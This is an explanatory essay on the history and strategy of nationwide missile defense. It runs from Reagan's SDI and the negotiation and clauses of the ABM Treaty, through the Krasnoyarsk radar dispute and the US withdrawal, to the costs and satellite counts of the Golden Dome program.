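President Reagan brought the criticism of leaving populations vulnerable into official policy in a televised speech on March 23, 1983. He asked whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them, and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He acknowledged that defenses paired with offensive weapons could look like part of an aggressive policy, and said the United States did not want that. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, replied within days that the plan was an attempt to disarm the Soviet Union by removing its ability to retaliate.

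The Strategic Defense Initiative grew out of this speech, and supporters and critics soon disagreed about what it was for. Reagan spoke of protecting everyone, but many officials had the more modest aim of making a Soviet attack on American forces harder to plan. A system built for that aim could have passed the test by effect, but its interceptors would have covered much of the country and so protected cities as well.

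Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty and was now Reagan's arms-control adviser, set two conditions for a new defense in a speech in Philadelphia in February 1985. It should be able to survive an attack on itself, since a vulnerable defense would tempt the other side to strike first. It should also be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding defense should cost less than the offensive weapons needed to overcome it. Otherwise the other side would add weapons. Reagan adopted both conditions as policy, and Congress wrote them into law.

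Nitze's second condition gave engineers a way to try to measure what McNamara and his critics had been arguing about. Suppose the United States must spend $3 million on interceptors to stop each additional warhead, and the Soviet Union can add a warhead for $1 million. Stopping 1,000 new warheads would cost the United States $3 billion, while building them would cost the Soviet Union $1 billion, so an arms race would favor the offense. If the two prices were reversed, the Soviet Union would have a good economic reason to stop adding warheads.

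But the condition assumes that an opponent will give up when the exchange rate is bad. By McNamara's figures, a Soviet Union that wanted to threaten 66 million Americans would already have faced a bad rate, but he expected it to pay anyway. Decoys may also be much cheaper than warheads, so comparing the cost of a defense with the price of warheads can make the defense look better than it is. The United States never deployed an SDI system against a Soviet attack.

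### Why good defenses might still be bad

In his 1984 article *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, the political scientist Charles Glaser set aside the technical and financial doubts and asked whether the superpowers would be safer if both had defenses that worked. He gave several reasons they might not be.

Perfect defenses might not last. A country that found a way to land a hundred warheads on a previously invulnerable opponent could kill perhaps 15 percent of its people, by the estimate in Enthoven and Smith's book, whereas a hundred more would add very little if a thousand could already land. Both governments would therefore race to improve their offenses and defenses, and each would fear that the other had already made a breakthrough. A treaty could slow the race, but a small amount of cheating would matter much more than it does between heavily armed countries.

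Glaser also pointed out that fear of nuclear war helps prevent conventional war. If defenses removed that fear, the superpowers might fight in Europe with tanks and aircraft, and the war could last long enough for one side to find a way through the other's defenses.

Imperfect defenses did worse in his analysis. If each side could still destroy the other, the defenses had achieved little. If they were good enough to make that uncertain, a government might think it could survive a war, especially by striking first.

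Glaser's conclusion is strongest against people who treated a working shield as obviously desirable. He showed that a shield has dangers of its own, but not that vulnerability is safe. Gray and Payne, writing in the same year, argued that the superpowers could reduce their offensive forces as they built defenses, so that neither ever had enough weapons to exploit a temporary advantage. That is a reasonable answer in principle, but it requires the two governments to cooperate closely for decades, and governments that could do that might have little need for the defenses.

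### Whether arsenals grew because of defenses

McNamara's prediction about the Soviet Union was never tested, because the United States did not build a heavy city defense. The best evidence about the superpowers comes from the American response to Soviet interceptors.

By late 1966 the United States had sped up the Poseidon submarine missile, ordered Minuteman III with three separately aimed warheads, and spent about $1.2 billion over five or six years on decoys and other ways of getting through defenses. McNamara described most of the new programs as a hedge against a full Soviet missile defense and Soviet MIRVs. The plans would give the United States 6,931 ballistic missile warheads on fewer than 1,700 missiles in 1976. The Soviet defense was projected to have 800 to 3,250 long-range interceptors by then, and perhaps 1,500 short-range ones, but the system the Soviet Union built around Moscow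 had 64 launchers.

This is good evidence that fear of a defense can lead a country to enlarge its arsenal, and that the size of the response may have little to do with the defense actually built. In Austin, McNamara admitted that the United States had "over-reacted", while McConnell took the American response as proof that the Soviet defense was not a complete waste, since it had cost the Americans so much.

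The United States also had reasons other than Soviet interceptors for putting multiple warheads on its missiles. In *Making the MIRV* (1975), the political scientist Ted Greenwood found that different parts of the government wanted them for different reasons, including the Air Force's wish to attack more targets. The ABM Treaty should have removed the need to overcome a nationwide Soviet defense, but the United States kept deploying the multiple-warhead Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles after 1972.

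Critics of McNamara give more weight to Soviet behavior. Ford complained in 1969 that McNamara had held back from missile defense to avoid provoking a Soviet buildup, and that the Soviet Union had greatly increased its forces anyway. The buildup exceeded McNamara's expectations. In late 1966 he thought the Soviet Union might have as many as 1,100 operational ICBMs by mid-1971. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons allowed it about 1,600, including those under construction, and the United States still had no working missile defense.

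The same agreement stopped the growth in launchers, but from the mid-1970s the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on its missiles, and by 1990 it had about 10,000 strategic warheads. Its largest missile, the SS-18, carried up to ten warheads and was well suited to attacking American silos. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, complained in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

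None of this contradicts the claim that a city defense would provoke a buildup, because arsenals can grow for other reasons. The Soviet Union in the 1960s had far fewer missiles than the United States and had just backed down over Cuba. It added multiple warheads about five years after the United States did. Much of the growth in its arsenal was a reaction to American offensive weapons, and McNamara had always said that countries build up because they fear for their retaliatory forces.

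The growth of the Soviet arsenal counts against the hope that leaving cities undefended would by itself keep arsenals small. If Soviet leaders had wanted only to threaten American cities, they would not have needed thousands of warheads accurate enough to hit silos. Gray and Payne thought Soviet leaders wanted to limit damage to their own country by destroying American missiles before launch. Soviet spending gives this view some support. McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had spent about two and a half times as much as the United States on defense against attack, and had gained very little protection from it.

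The Soviet Union did not greatly enlarge its arsenal in response to SDI, but for several years it refused to make cuts. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Gorbachev later dropped this demand, and the two countries signed the START treaty in 1991 without a new limit on defenses. By then SDI looked much less likely to produce a shield, and the Soviet Union had other problems.

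Britain's Chevaline program is a clearer case than any of these, since its only purpose was to defeat interceptors that actually existed. The superpowers had so many other reasons to add warheads that it is hard to tell how many they added because of defenses. A modest defense is a greater threat to countries with small forces, and their reactions are easier to trace.

### The morality of leaving people undefended

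Much of the objection to McNamara's position was moral. Schelling had compared the nuclear balance to the old practice of exchanging hostages, but the civilians in this case had not agreed to be hostages. Critics thought that a government's first duty was to protect its citizens, and that it had no right to leave them exposed to reassure an enemy. McNamara took this argument seriously and told Johnson that it was extremely hard to defend a policy that "appeared to be denying protection to our people".

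He defended the policy by arguing that it would save more lives, and his table allows a rough calculation of whether it would. If Posture B reduced American deaths from 100 million to 75 million after a Soviet response, it would lower expected deaths unless it also raised the chance of war by more than a third. Posture A reduced deaths only to 90 million, so an increase of about a ninth would cancel the benefit. If the Soviet Union never responded, Posture B would lower expected deaths unless it made war ten times more likely.

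The calculation leaves out Soviet deaths, the financial cost, and York's expectation that further rounds of the arms race would raise the toll past 100 million. It also leaves out Wheeler's belief that a defense would make Soviet leaders more cautious and war less likely. No one could measure how much a city defense would change the chance of war, if at all, but both sides argued as if the answer were obvious.

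Some critics would reject the calculation because it treats the deliberate exposure of civilians as one harm to be weighed against others. But defending cities ends the threat to civilians only if the defense is nearly perfect. Once the Soviet Union had responded to the defense, Posture B would still have left 75 million Americans to die in a war, and the United States would still have threatened to kill tens of millions of Soviet citizens in return. Reagan saw this, so he asked for a defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Nothing his scientists could build came close, so in practice the country could either leave people undefended or defend some of them badly.

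## How the ABM Treaty drew the line

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union legally bound themselves to leave most of their people undefended against long-range missiles. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on May 26, and the US Senate approved it in August by 88 votes to 2. In the preamble, the two governments declared that limits on missile defenses would help curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The treaty does not define a stabilizing defense, and most of its rules concern where interceptors and radars may stand, how many there may be, and which way some radars must face.

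### The main clauses

In Article I, each country promised not to defend its national territory against long-range missiles and "not to provide a base for such a defense". It also promised not to defend any individual region, except as Article III allowed. When Secretary of State William Rogers sent the treaty to Nixon, the State Department (1972) explained that the ban on a "base" covered radars able to support a nationwide defense, even if a country had built them for another purpose.

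Article III allowed each country two deployment areas, one centered on its capital and one containing ICBM silos. Each area was a circle with a radius of 150 kilometers and could hold no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. Around the capital, a country could place radars only within six complexes, each at most three kilometers across, but their power was not limited. Around the silos, it could place radars anywhere in the circle, but only two large ones and eighteen smaller ones.

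The circles limited where a country could put its interceptors, but not how far they could fly. Spartan had a range of several hundred kilometers, and Minneapolis is a little over 400 kilometers from Grand Forks, so a site defending silos could also give some protection to distant cities. The treaty kept this protection small by allowing only 200 interceptors, which could stop at most 200 warheads, a small fraction of the Soviet arsenal.

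The centers of the two areas also had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. According to the summary accompanying the text in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, the distance was meant to prevent a regional defense zone or the beginnings of a nationwide system. Without this rule, the Soviet Union could have chosen the missile field at Kozelsk, a little over 200 kilometers southwest of Moscow. The two areas would have overlapped, and all 200 interceptors could have been in the most populous part of the country.

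The American negotiators had wanted the treaty to place the Soviet silo site east of the Urals. The State Department's *Paper Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, a briefing for Nixon before the Moscow summit, explains that this land was relatively unpopulated, so a defense there would raise less concern that it could protect the population. All six fields of the large SS-9 missile were there too. The Soviet delegation refused to name any region in the text, so the two sides settled on a distance of 1,300 kilometers from Moscow, which had much the same effect because a site that far east would be close to the Urals.

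Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Limits on location would have done little to restrict these systems, because a country could move them from silos to cities, and interceptors in orbit would pass over both. Article V also banned launchers that could fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly, because 100 of them might have fired as many interceptors as several hundred ordinary launchers.

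Under Article VI, a country could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect approaching missiles, but it can't track the warheads to targets in the interior after they pass overhead. A radar deep inside the country, or one on the border facing inward, could help guide interceptors defending the interior. The article also prohibited giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range ballistic missiles.

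### How two sites became the compromise

Kissinger was at first skeptical of any strict limit on defenses. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a complete ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would help the Soviet Union retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the damage the Soviet Union could do in return would probably affect a President's resolve in a crisis. Kissinger therefore accepted the reasoning behind the test by effect, that defenses weaken the other side's retaliation, but saw this as an advantage for the United States.

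In April 1970 the United States offered to limit missile defenses to the two capitals, and the Soviet Union accepted. Nixon was then asking Congress for money to defend missile silos while his negotiators were proposing to forbid such defenses. Documents published by the National Security Archive show two members of Kissinger's staff estimating in January 1971 that four Safeguard sites would save only about ten Minuteman missiles from the worst attack projected for 1979. They thought a capitals-only agreement would give the White House a plausible reason to abandon the four sites. Nixon instead ordered a new proposal in March to bring the negotiating position "in line with our budget requests".

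| Date | Proposed by | American sites | Soviet sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Capital | Capital |
| March 1971 | United States | Four at silos | Capital |
| July 1971 | United States | Capital or three at silos | Capital or three at silos |
| August 1971 | United States | Capital or two at silos | Capital or two at silos |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Capital and one at silos | Capital and one at silos |
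| Early April 1972 | Soviet Union | Capital and one at silos | Capital and two at silos |
| April 22, 1972 | Soviet Union, accepted | Capital and one at silos | Capital and one at silos |

The American proposals of July and August 1971 were less equal than they looked, because the Soviet Union already had a site at Moscow and would have had to give it up to defend any silos. Soviet negotiators thought the four-to-one offer absurd. Kissinger admitted in August 1971 to Harold Brown, then a member of the American delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He wanted to keep them because the administration had asked Congress for them and because they put pressure on the Soviet Union to negotiate.

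Soviet negotiators insisted that each side have identical rights. In April 1972 they asked for a second silo site, arguing that their missile fields were smaller and one site would protect fewer missiles. Nixon's staff called this reasoning specious, since the capacity of a defense depends on its interceptors and radars. The two sides instead increased the radius of the circles from 75 to 150 kilometers, which quadrupled the area and let a Soviet site take in more silos.

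Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, and two Soviet colleagues arrived at the final arrangement in a conversation on a flight from Lapland to Helsinki. Days later in Moscow, Brezhnev read the terms to Kissinger as his own response to an American proposal. Kissinger was irritated that Garthoff had reached the terms before him, but accepted them. The agreed pair of sites was the one the Soviet delegation had sought the previous September. In return, Kissinger got the Soviet Union to include submarine missiles in the accompanying agreement on offensive weapons.

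The promise in Article I not to defend the national territory also came from the Soviet side. The negotiator Aleksandr Shchukin suggested it on November 30, 1971, while objecting to an American proposal to ban future types of missile defense. The chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, considered it evidence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. His delegation also suspected that the Soviets hoped a broad promise would spare them specific limits on radars and new technology. The Americans accepted the promise, kept pressing for the specific limits, and got most of them.

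### One site each

In a protocol signed on July 3, 1974, Nixon and Brezhnev limited each country to one deployment area, and both gave up the sites they had not built. The Soviet Union kept Moscow and the United States kept Grand Forks, which Congress voted to deactivate little more than a year later.

In 1972 some negotiators proposed postponing the second sites for a few years, but the Pentagon objected. By 1974 Congress had refused to pay for a defense of Washington, and the Soviet Union had shown little interest in defending silos. The protocol therefore required neither side to give up anything it wanted, and it removed the possibility that one would change its mind and make the other follow.

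*ABM Treaty*, a history by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes an option for each country to dismantle its site and build the other kind. Each could do this one time, after giving notice, in a year when the treaty was due for its five-yearly review. The United States could have moved its defense from silos to Washington, and the Soviet Union from Moscow to silos. The two governments were thus willing to treat defending missiles and defending a capital as interchangeable, which a strict test based on what is defended would not allow.

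### Breakout and what satellites could see

Article XII left each country to check the other's compliance with its own technical means, chiefly satellites. A satellite can count launchers, measure the distance between sites and show which way a radar faces, but it can't show why a government built them. Yet the treaty's definitions refer to purpose. A radar counts as an ABM radar, for example, if a country built it for missile defense or has tested that type of radar "in an ABM mode". American negotiators tried to tie these words to observable signs. They said they would consider an anti-aircraft missile "tested in an ABM mode" if, for instance, the Soviet Union fired it at a target flying like a long-range missile, or to an altitude above where aircraft fly.

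The treaty's negotiators were most worried about breakout, the rapid expansion of a permitted limited defense into a nationwide one. Large radars take the longest to build and are the hardest to hide, while interceptors can be made in factories and stored. The Safeguard site at Grand Forks reached full operation six years after the Senate vote that saved the program. If radars take six years to build and interceptors take two, the opponent of a country starting from nothing has about six years to respond after construction begins. If the radars already exist, the opponent has two years, or less if the country has secretly stockpiled interceptors. An opponent that fears such a short warning may add weapons in advance, as McNamara did when he planned for a nationwide Soviet defense that never appeared.

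The United States therefore sought to limit all large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The two sides agreed to measure each radar by its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters. The limit was three million, so a radar with a 100-square-meter antenna could emit an average of 30 kilowatts. The limit matched Safeguard's missile site radar. Soviet negotiators seemed to accept the figure in April 1972, but then claimed to have thought the American radar was about 15 to 20 times more powerful. They gave way just before the summit.

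The treaty's final wording, given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), exempted radars used to track objects in space or verify treaties. Nixon's staff thought these were the easiest radars to distinguish from missile defense radars. The exemption depended more than any other radar rule on knowing a radar's purpose, and it caused the treaty's most serious dispute.

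### The Krasnoyarsk radar

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis examined why states that want only to be safe so often frighten one another. When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbors may feel less secure and arm in turn. Jervis argued that this problem is less severe when defense has the advantage over attack and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The danger is greatest when attack has the advantage and the two kinds of preparation look alike, because a peaceful state must then arm like an aggressor and others cannot recognize it as peaceful.

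Interceptors are defensive weapons, but placing them over a city can be part of a plan to strike first, because they would blunt the other side's retaliation. Jervis's question is whether an opponent can distinguish such a defense from one that protects a country's own ability to retaliate. The interceptors alone reveal little, because a Sprint missile can guard either a silo or a city. The ABM Treaty tried to make the difference visible by limiting each country to a few permitted arrangements, so that anything else would be suspicious.

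In 1983 American satellites found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. President Reagan's reports to Congress put it about 750 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and described it as facing northeast across some 4,000 kilometers of Soviet territory. There were three plausible purposes:

- If the radar was part of a missile defense, it was illegal because it was far from both Moscow and any permitted silo site.
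- If it was for early warning, it was illegal because it was inland and did not face outward.
- If it was for tracking satellites, it was legal.

The Soviet Union said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking satellites. American officials replied that it looked the same as Soviet early-warning radars and that its position and angle were poor for watching space. They did not have to show that it was meant to direct interceptors, because an early-warning radar at that location also violated the treaty. The treaty's location rules greatly narrowed the dispute, but its exemption for space-tracking radars kept it going for six years.

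Three members of Congress visited the unfinished radar in 1987 and thought it very unlikely that the Soviet Union meant it to direct interceptors. It operated at a low frequency that nuclear explosions would easily disrupt, and nothing nearby defended it. In October 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted that it was an open violation of the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it. Former Soviet officials later explained that it was meant to close a gap in the warning system toward the North Pacific, where American submarines patrolled, and that building one radar inland was cheaper than building two in the far north.

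If that account is right, the illegal radar would probably have passed a test based on its effect. Better warning would have made Soviet leaders less afraid of a surprise attack, and a single undefended radar would have done little to stop American missiles. The United States still had good reason to object. Accepting one inland radar because its purpose seemed harmless would have made it harder to object to the next, and several could have formed the "base" that Article I prohibited.

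The rules could also restrict radars that posed even less risk of breakout. In the 1980s the United States began replacing its old warning radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England with phased-array models. Neither radar was well placed to guide the defense of American cities, but the State Department had acknowledged in 1972 that Article VI barred both countries from placing new warning radars in third countries, though it did not affect existing ones. American officials called the work modernization, while the Soviet Union called it a violation and offered to stop building at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped the work.

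### How closely the treaty follows the test

The silo site passes the test if judged by what it protects, but the treaty made silos hard to defend well. Its ban on mobile systems ruled out hiding interceptors among the MX shelters, and it limited each silo site to 100 interceptors when an attacker might send 1,000 warheads or more. These limits would have been unnecessary if protecting retaliatory forces were always good for stability. The negotiators imposed them because equipment that protects silos could also help protect a country, and satellites could not reliably tell a silo defense from a national one.

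The capital site only partly fits the distinction between defending retaliatory forces and defending populations. Interceptors that protect a country's leaders also protect the residents of its capital, and those around Moscow weakened Britain's ability to retaliate.

Article III owes more to the demand for equality than to the theory that defenses should protect retaliatory forces rather than populations. It let the United States defend its capital, which Congress would not fund, and let the Soviet Union defend silos in a way that did not interest it. If either government had applied the theory strictly, it would have wanted a silo site on each side and no defense of Moscow. Instead, each kept the site it had, gave the other a matching right, and set limits low enough that the difference between the sites did not matter.

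The rest of the treaty reflects the theory much more clearly. The ban on defending the national territory, the limits on radars and the 1,300-kilometer rule all preserved each side's confidence that its missiles would reach their targets. Judged by effect, the treaty as a whole did well for the two countries that signed it, because it was close to a complete ban on missile defense, with exceptions too small to threaten either country's ability to retaliate.

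It did nothing, however, to protect the silos from attack. In a formal statement on May 9, 1972, Gerard Smith said that one aim of further negotiations was to reduce threats to retaliatory forces. He warned that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two countries did not agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years. Kissinger's office likewise expected that the country could leave the treaty and build a defense designed for silos if Soviet weapons came to threaten American retaliatory forces. No agreement on fuller limits took effect within five years, and Soviet missiles became more dangerous to Minuteman, but the United States stayed in the treaty. At the first review, in 1977, both governments agreed that the treaty was working and did not need amendment.

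### The American withdrawal

American plans to defend the whole country later put the treaty under pressure. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a looser interpretation, under which Article V did not bar developing and testing space-based defenses that used new technologies such as lasers. Several of the treaty's negotiators rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration returned to the original one.

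In January 2000 the Clinton administration proposed amending the treaty so that each country could give up its permitted site and build a limited defense of its national territory. The United States would put 100 interceptors in Alaska, the same number as at Grand Forks, and let its existing early warning radars help guide them. The officials correctly assured Russia that so small a system would not weaken its deterrent, which had thousands of warheads.

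Russia refused the proposal, which would have ended Article I's ban on nationwide defense and made warning radars part of such a defense. Russia would have lost most of its protection against breakout. A hundred interceptors did not threaten its ability to retaliate, but the radars might have supported many more. The proposal would have affected China more, because China had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States. China was not a party to the treaty, so it had no say in amending it.

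President George W. Bush wanted to be free of the treaty altogether. In a speech on May 1, 2001, he called for moving beyond its constraints and adopting a new policy that relied on both offensive and defensive forces. His administration argued mainly that the danger had changed. It expected countries such as North Korea and Iraq to acquire long-range missiles, and doubted that the threat of retaliation would reliably deter them. *The ABM Treaty*, a summary in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, reports that officials saw the ban in Article V as an obstacle to defending against "rogue states or terrorists".

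The argument about terrorists was weak, since no terrorist group had a long-range missile or was close to having one. The argument about North Korea was stronger, though Russia doubted the danger was near. A limited defense offers the most protection against a country with a few missiles and an unpredictable government, but the treaty prohibited a nationwide defense against such a country just as firmly as one against Russia.

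The administration also had a practical reason to leave the treaty. The Pentagon planned to test interceptors on ships and lasers on aircraft, and to use radars not built for missile defense. In July 2001 its compliance group reported that some of these tests could violate the treaty. Bush could have sought narrower changes to permit them. Russia wanted to keep the treaty, or at least some limits on future defenses, and Bush and President Vladimir Putin failed to agree when they met in Texas that November.

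Under Article XV, either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. Bush gave notice on December 13, 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, and the treaty ended on June 13, 2002. Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security because Russian missiles could overcome any new defense. Judged by its effect, the system he described was harmless. The day after the treaty ended, Russia withdrew from START II, a 1993 agreement that had never taken effect. It would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the weapons that did most to make a first strike attractive.

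## Nationwide missile defense today and what AI would add

After the ABM Treaty ended in 2002, the United States built a small nationwide defense of the kind the treaty had prohibited. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 had already set the goal of a limited defense against countries such as North Korea, while relying on nuclear deterrence against Russia and China. In 2016 the Pentagon had 30 interceptors in Alaska and California and planned to add 14. The Obama administration said these defenses were "not intended to affect the strategic balance with Russia", as quoted in *Deterrence, Missile Defense and Arms Control* (Trachtenberg 2026), a collection of essays for the National Institute for Public Policy.

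President Trump dropped that limit in an executive order of January 27, 2025. Under the order, the United States would defend "its citizens and critical infrastructure" against any foreign aerial attack and guarantee its ability to retaliate after a first strike (Federal Register, 2025). The program was briefly called Iron Dome and is now called Golden Dome.

Golden Dome's interceptors are supposed to protect both citizens, which is destabilizing under the test by target, and the ability to retaliate, which is stabilizing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs the Building of the Iron Dome* (2025) emphasized retaliation, saying the shield would deter adversaries by "empowering the United States with a second-strike capability". But the most secure part of the American retaliatory force is on submarines at sea, which need no interceptors, so a shield over the whole country would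 add much more protection for people than for retaliation. Under the test by effect, the result depends on how many Russian or Chinese warheads the shield could stop after an American first strike.

### What it would cost and where it stands

The Pentagon has not published its design. The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO, which advises Congress on spending, estimated in May 2026 that a system able to do what the order asks would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes the design that CBO assumed:

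- 7,800 satellites that would attack missiles soon after launch
- three ground sites with 60 long-range interceptors each
- four ground sites with 48 smaller interceptors each
- 35 regional sites to defend against whatever got through, including cruise missiles

The satellites account for $743 billion of the total. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* quotes CBO's finding that the satellites could engage only ten missiles launched at about the same time. Each satellite would cost about $22 million and last five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000. CBO thought the whole system could handle an attack by a country such as North Korea, but that a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack would overwhelm it.

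General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand the design. But the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). CBO suggested that the Pentagon might be planning a smaller system, paying for part of it from other budgets, or both.

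In September 2026 Guetlein gave the first public outline of the plan. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect mostly existing equipment to defend against an attack by a country such as North Korea and against a "decapitation" strike on American leaders. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies such as lasers. Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026) reports that officials hope to field an early version by the end of 2027.

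The program's funding is uncertain. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027, nearly all of it in a separate budget bill that Congress may not pass. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* offers $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* puts the shortfall at about $8.1 billion. In November the program's deputy director told reporters that the program was still using money from the year before, so a temporary budget had not slowed the work, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

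The armed satellites are the part of the program most likely to be cancelled. The Cipher Brief's *Costly Illusion of Golden Dome* reports that Guetlein has told Congress that if interception from space is not "affordable and scalable, we will not produce it". Democrats, who have questioned the program's cost and purpose, take control of Congress in January 2027. Twelve companies are competing to design the satellites. The Insider, a Russian-language news site relaying a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon has dropped SpaceX and two others from the control-software part of the contest.

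### Why interceptors in space need such large numbers

A space-based interceptor is a satellite that would ram a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines are burning. A hit then can stop all of the missile's warheads before it releases them or any decoys. But satellites in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most of them are out of range of any given launch.

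In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026) calculated how many satellites various targets would require, using a method that two supporters of space-based interceptors had published in 1990. One target is a field of 110 Chinese silos near Hami, which probably hold missiles that burn for about 190 seconds. If the United States needs 15 seconds to detect a launch and release interceptors that fly at 4 kilometers per second, each interceptor has 175 seconds left, enough to travel 700 kilometers. With the 25-kilometer radius of the silo field added, each interceptor covers a circle of about 1.65 million square kilometers.

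The satellites pass over the whole area between about 42 degrees north and south, roughly 345 million square kilometers, so only one in about 209 is within range of Hami at any moment. Keeping one in range for each of the 110 missiles takes about 23,000 satellites.

The time before release, which includes any time for a human decision, makes a large difference:

| Missiles to stop | Time before warheads are safe from interception | Satellites if release takes 15 seconds | 30 seconds | 45 seconds |
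|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four North Korean missiles with hypothetical fast-burning engines | 100 seconds | 3,830 | 5,646 | 9,141 |
| 110 Chinese silo missiles | 190 seconds | 22,985 | 27,319 | 33,007 |
| 34 Russian Sarmat silo missiles | 345 seconds | 2,420 | 2,646 | 2,906 |

These figures assume that every interceptor works and reaches full speed instantly. The Russian case also allows interception up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missile would have released most of its warheads. Lair and colleagues gave Sarmat the same burn time as the old missile it replaces, but other analysts think it burns faster, which would raise the number.

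By the same calculation, countering one more Chinese missile silo at Hami would require about 209 more satellites. Lair and colleagues used a deliberately low price that works out to about $4.3 million per satellite, including launch, which would bring the cost to the United States to about $900 million. At CBO's price it would be about $4.6 billion. China can almost certainly build a missile and a silo for less, so on these figures the satellites fail Nitze's requirement that adding defense should cost less than adding offense. A new missile thousands of kilometers from Hami might require no extra satellites, because other satellites would be overhead. China would therefore gain most by launching many missiles at once from one area.

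### Whether a weak shield still provokes a buildup

The physicists Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego doubt that Golden Dome could stop a serious attack. They reported in *Golden Dome* (2025) that the United States had spent almost $500 billion on ballistic missile defense over 70 years without demonstrating that any system could intercept a single warhead in the conditions of a nuclear attack. In a November 2026 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, they argued that even a shield that doesn't work would make nuclear war more likely.

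Lamb and Grego argue that Russia and China will plan for what the shield might become, because the United States has announced a very ambitious goal and may spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it. McNamara reacted to the Moscow defenses in the same way. Lamb and Grego expect both countries to deploy more warheads and decoys, along with weapons that can bypass the defense or attack it.

Their main evidence is the set of weapons that Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 as a response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty:

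- Sarmat, a very large silo-based missile with enough range to approach the United States from the south, where it has fewer radars and defenses
- Avangard, a glider that maneuvers through the atmosphere after a rocket launches it
- Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that would attack coastal cities
- Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with a very long range

Russia had reasons besides missile defense to want some of these weapons, and Avangard grew out of Soviet research from the 1980s. The American withdrawal may have done more to speed up these programs than to start them. Weapons that can get past a defense help stability by preserving Russia's ability to retaliate. But Sarmat, a silo missile that can carry ten or more warheads, would also be well suited to a first strike and an attractive target for one.

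New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Russia can now respond to Golden Dome by putting reserve warheads on missiles it already has, which is much faster than building interceptors. Russia and China had already objected to Golden Dome in a joint statement in May 2025, calling it deeply destabilizing and complaining that it ignored the connection between offensive and defensive weapons.

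Lamb and Grego also warn that if Russia or China thought a finished constellation would take away its ability to retaliate, it would have a reason to attack the satellites while the United States was still launching them. Both countries have tested weapons that can destroy satellites. Ground-based defenses do not create this danger to the same degree.

Trachtenberg thinks fears of this kind are left over from the Cold War. In a 2016 essay he noted that Russia's deployed strategic warheads rose from 1,566 in 2011 to 1,735 in early 2016, while the American number fell from 1,790 to 1,481. Russia was building new missiles in those years even though the United States had only a limited defense. He also cited a study predicting that a strong space-based defense would discourage other countries from building missiles by making them a worse investment.

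Russia did not need new weapons to overcome a few dozen interceptors. Lamb and Grego think it was preparing for a much larger American defense, while Trachtenberg thinks it pursued the weapons for other reasons. The warhead counts fit both explanations. The study's prediction is harder to accept because it requires interceptors to be cheaper than missiles.

Trachtenberg also objects that American policy has not deliberately targeted civilians since the 1970s. He is right that the popular picture of two countries simply threatening each other's cities is out of date. But Golden Dome would affect Russian and Chinese retaliation, and what those governments need to be able to destroy does not change when American targeting does. His collection urges Congress to help the Pentagon put reserve warheads back on American missiles. Moscow and Beijing would consider those warheads and the shield together,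 as the Soviet Union was likely to consider MIRVs and Safeguard.

### The case for a shield against small attacks

The best argument for Golden Dome is that it could defend against small attacks. A government losing a conventional war might fire a few nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into stopping. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* cites such threats as one reason for the program, along with the possibility that North Korean missiles will become as sophisticated as Russian ones.

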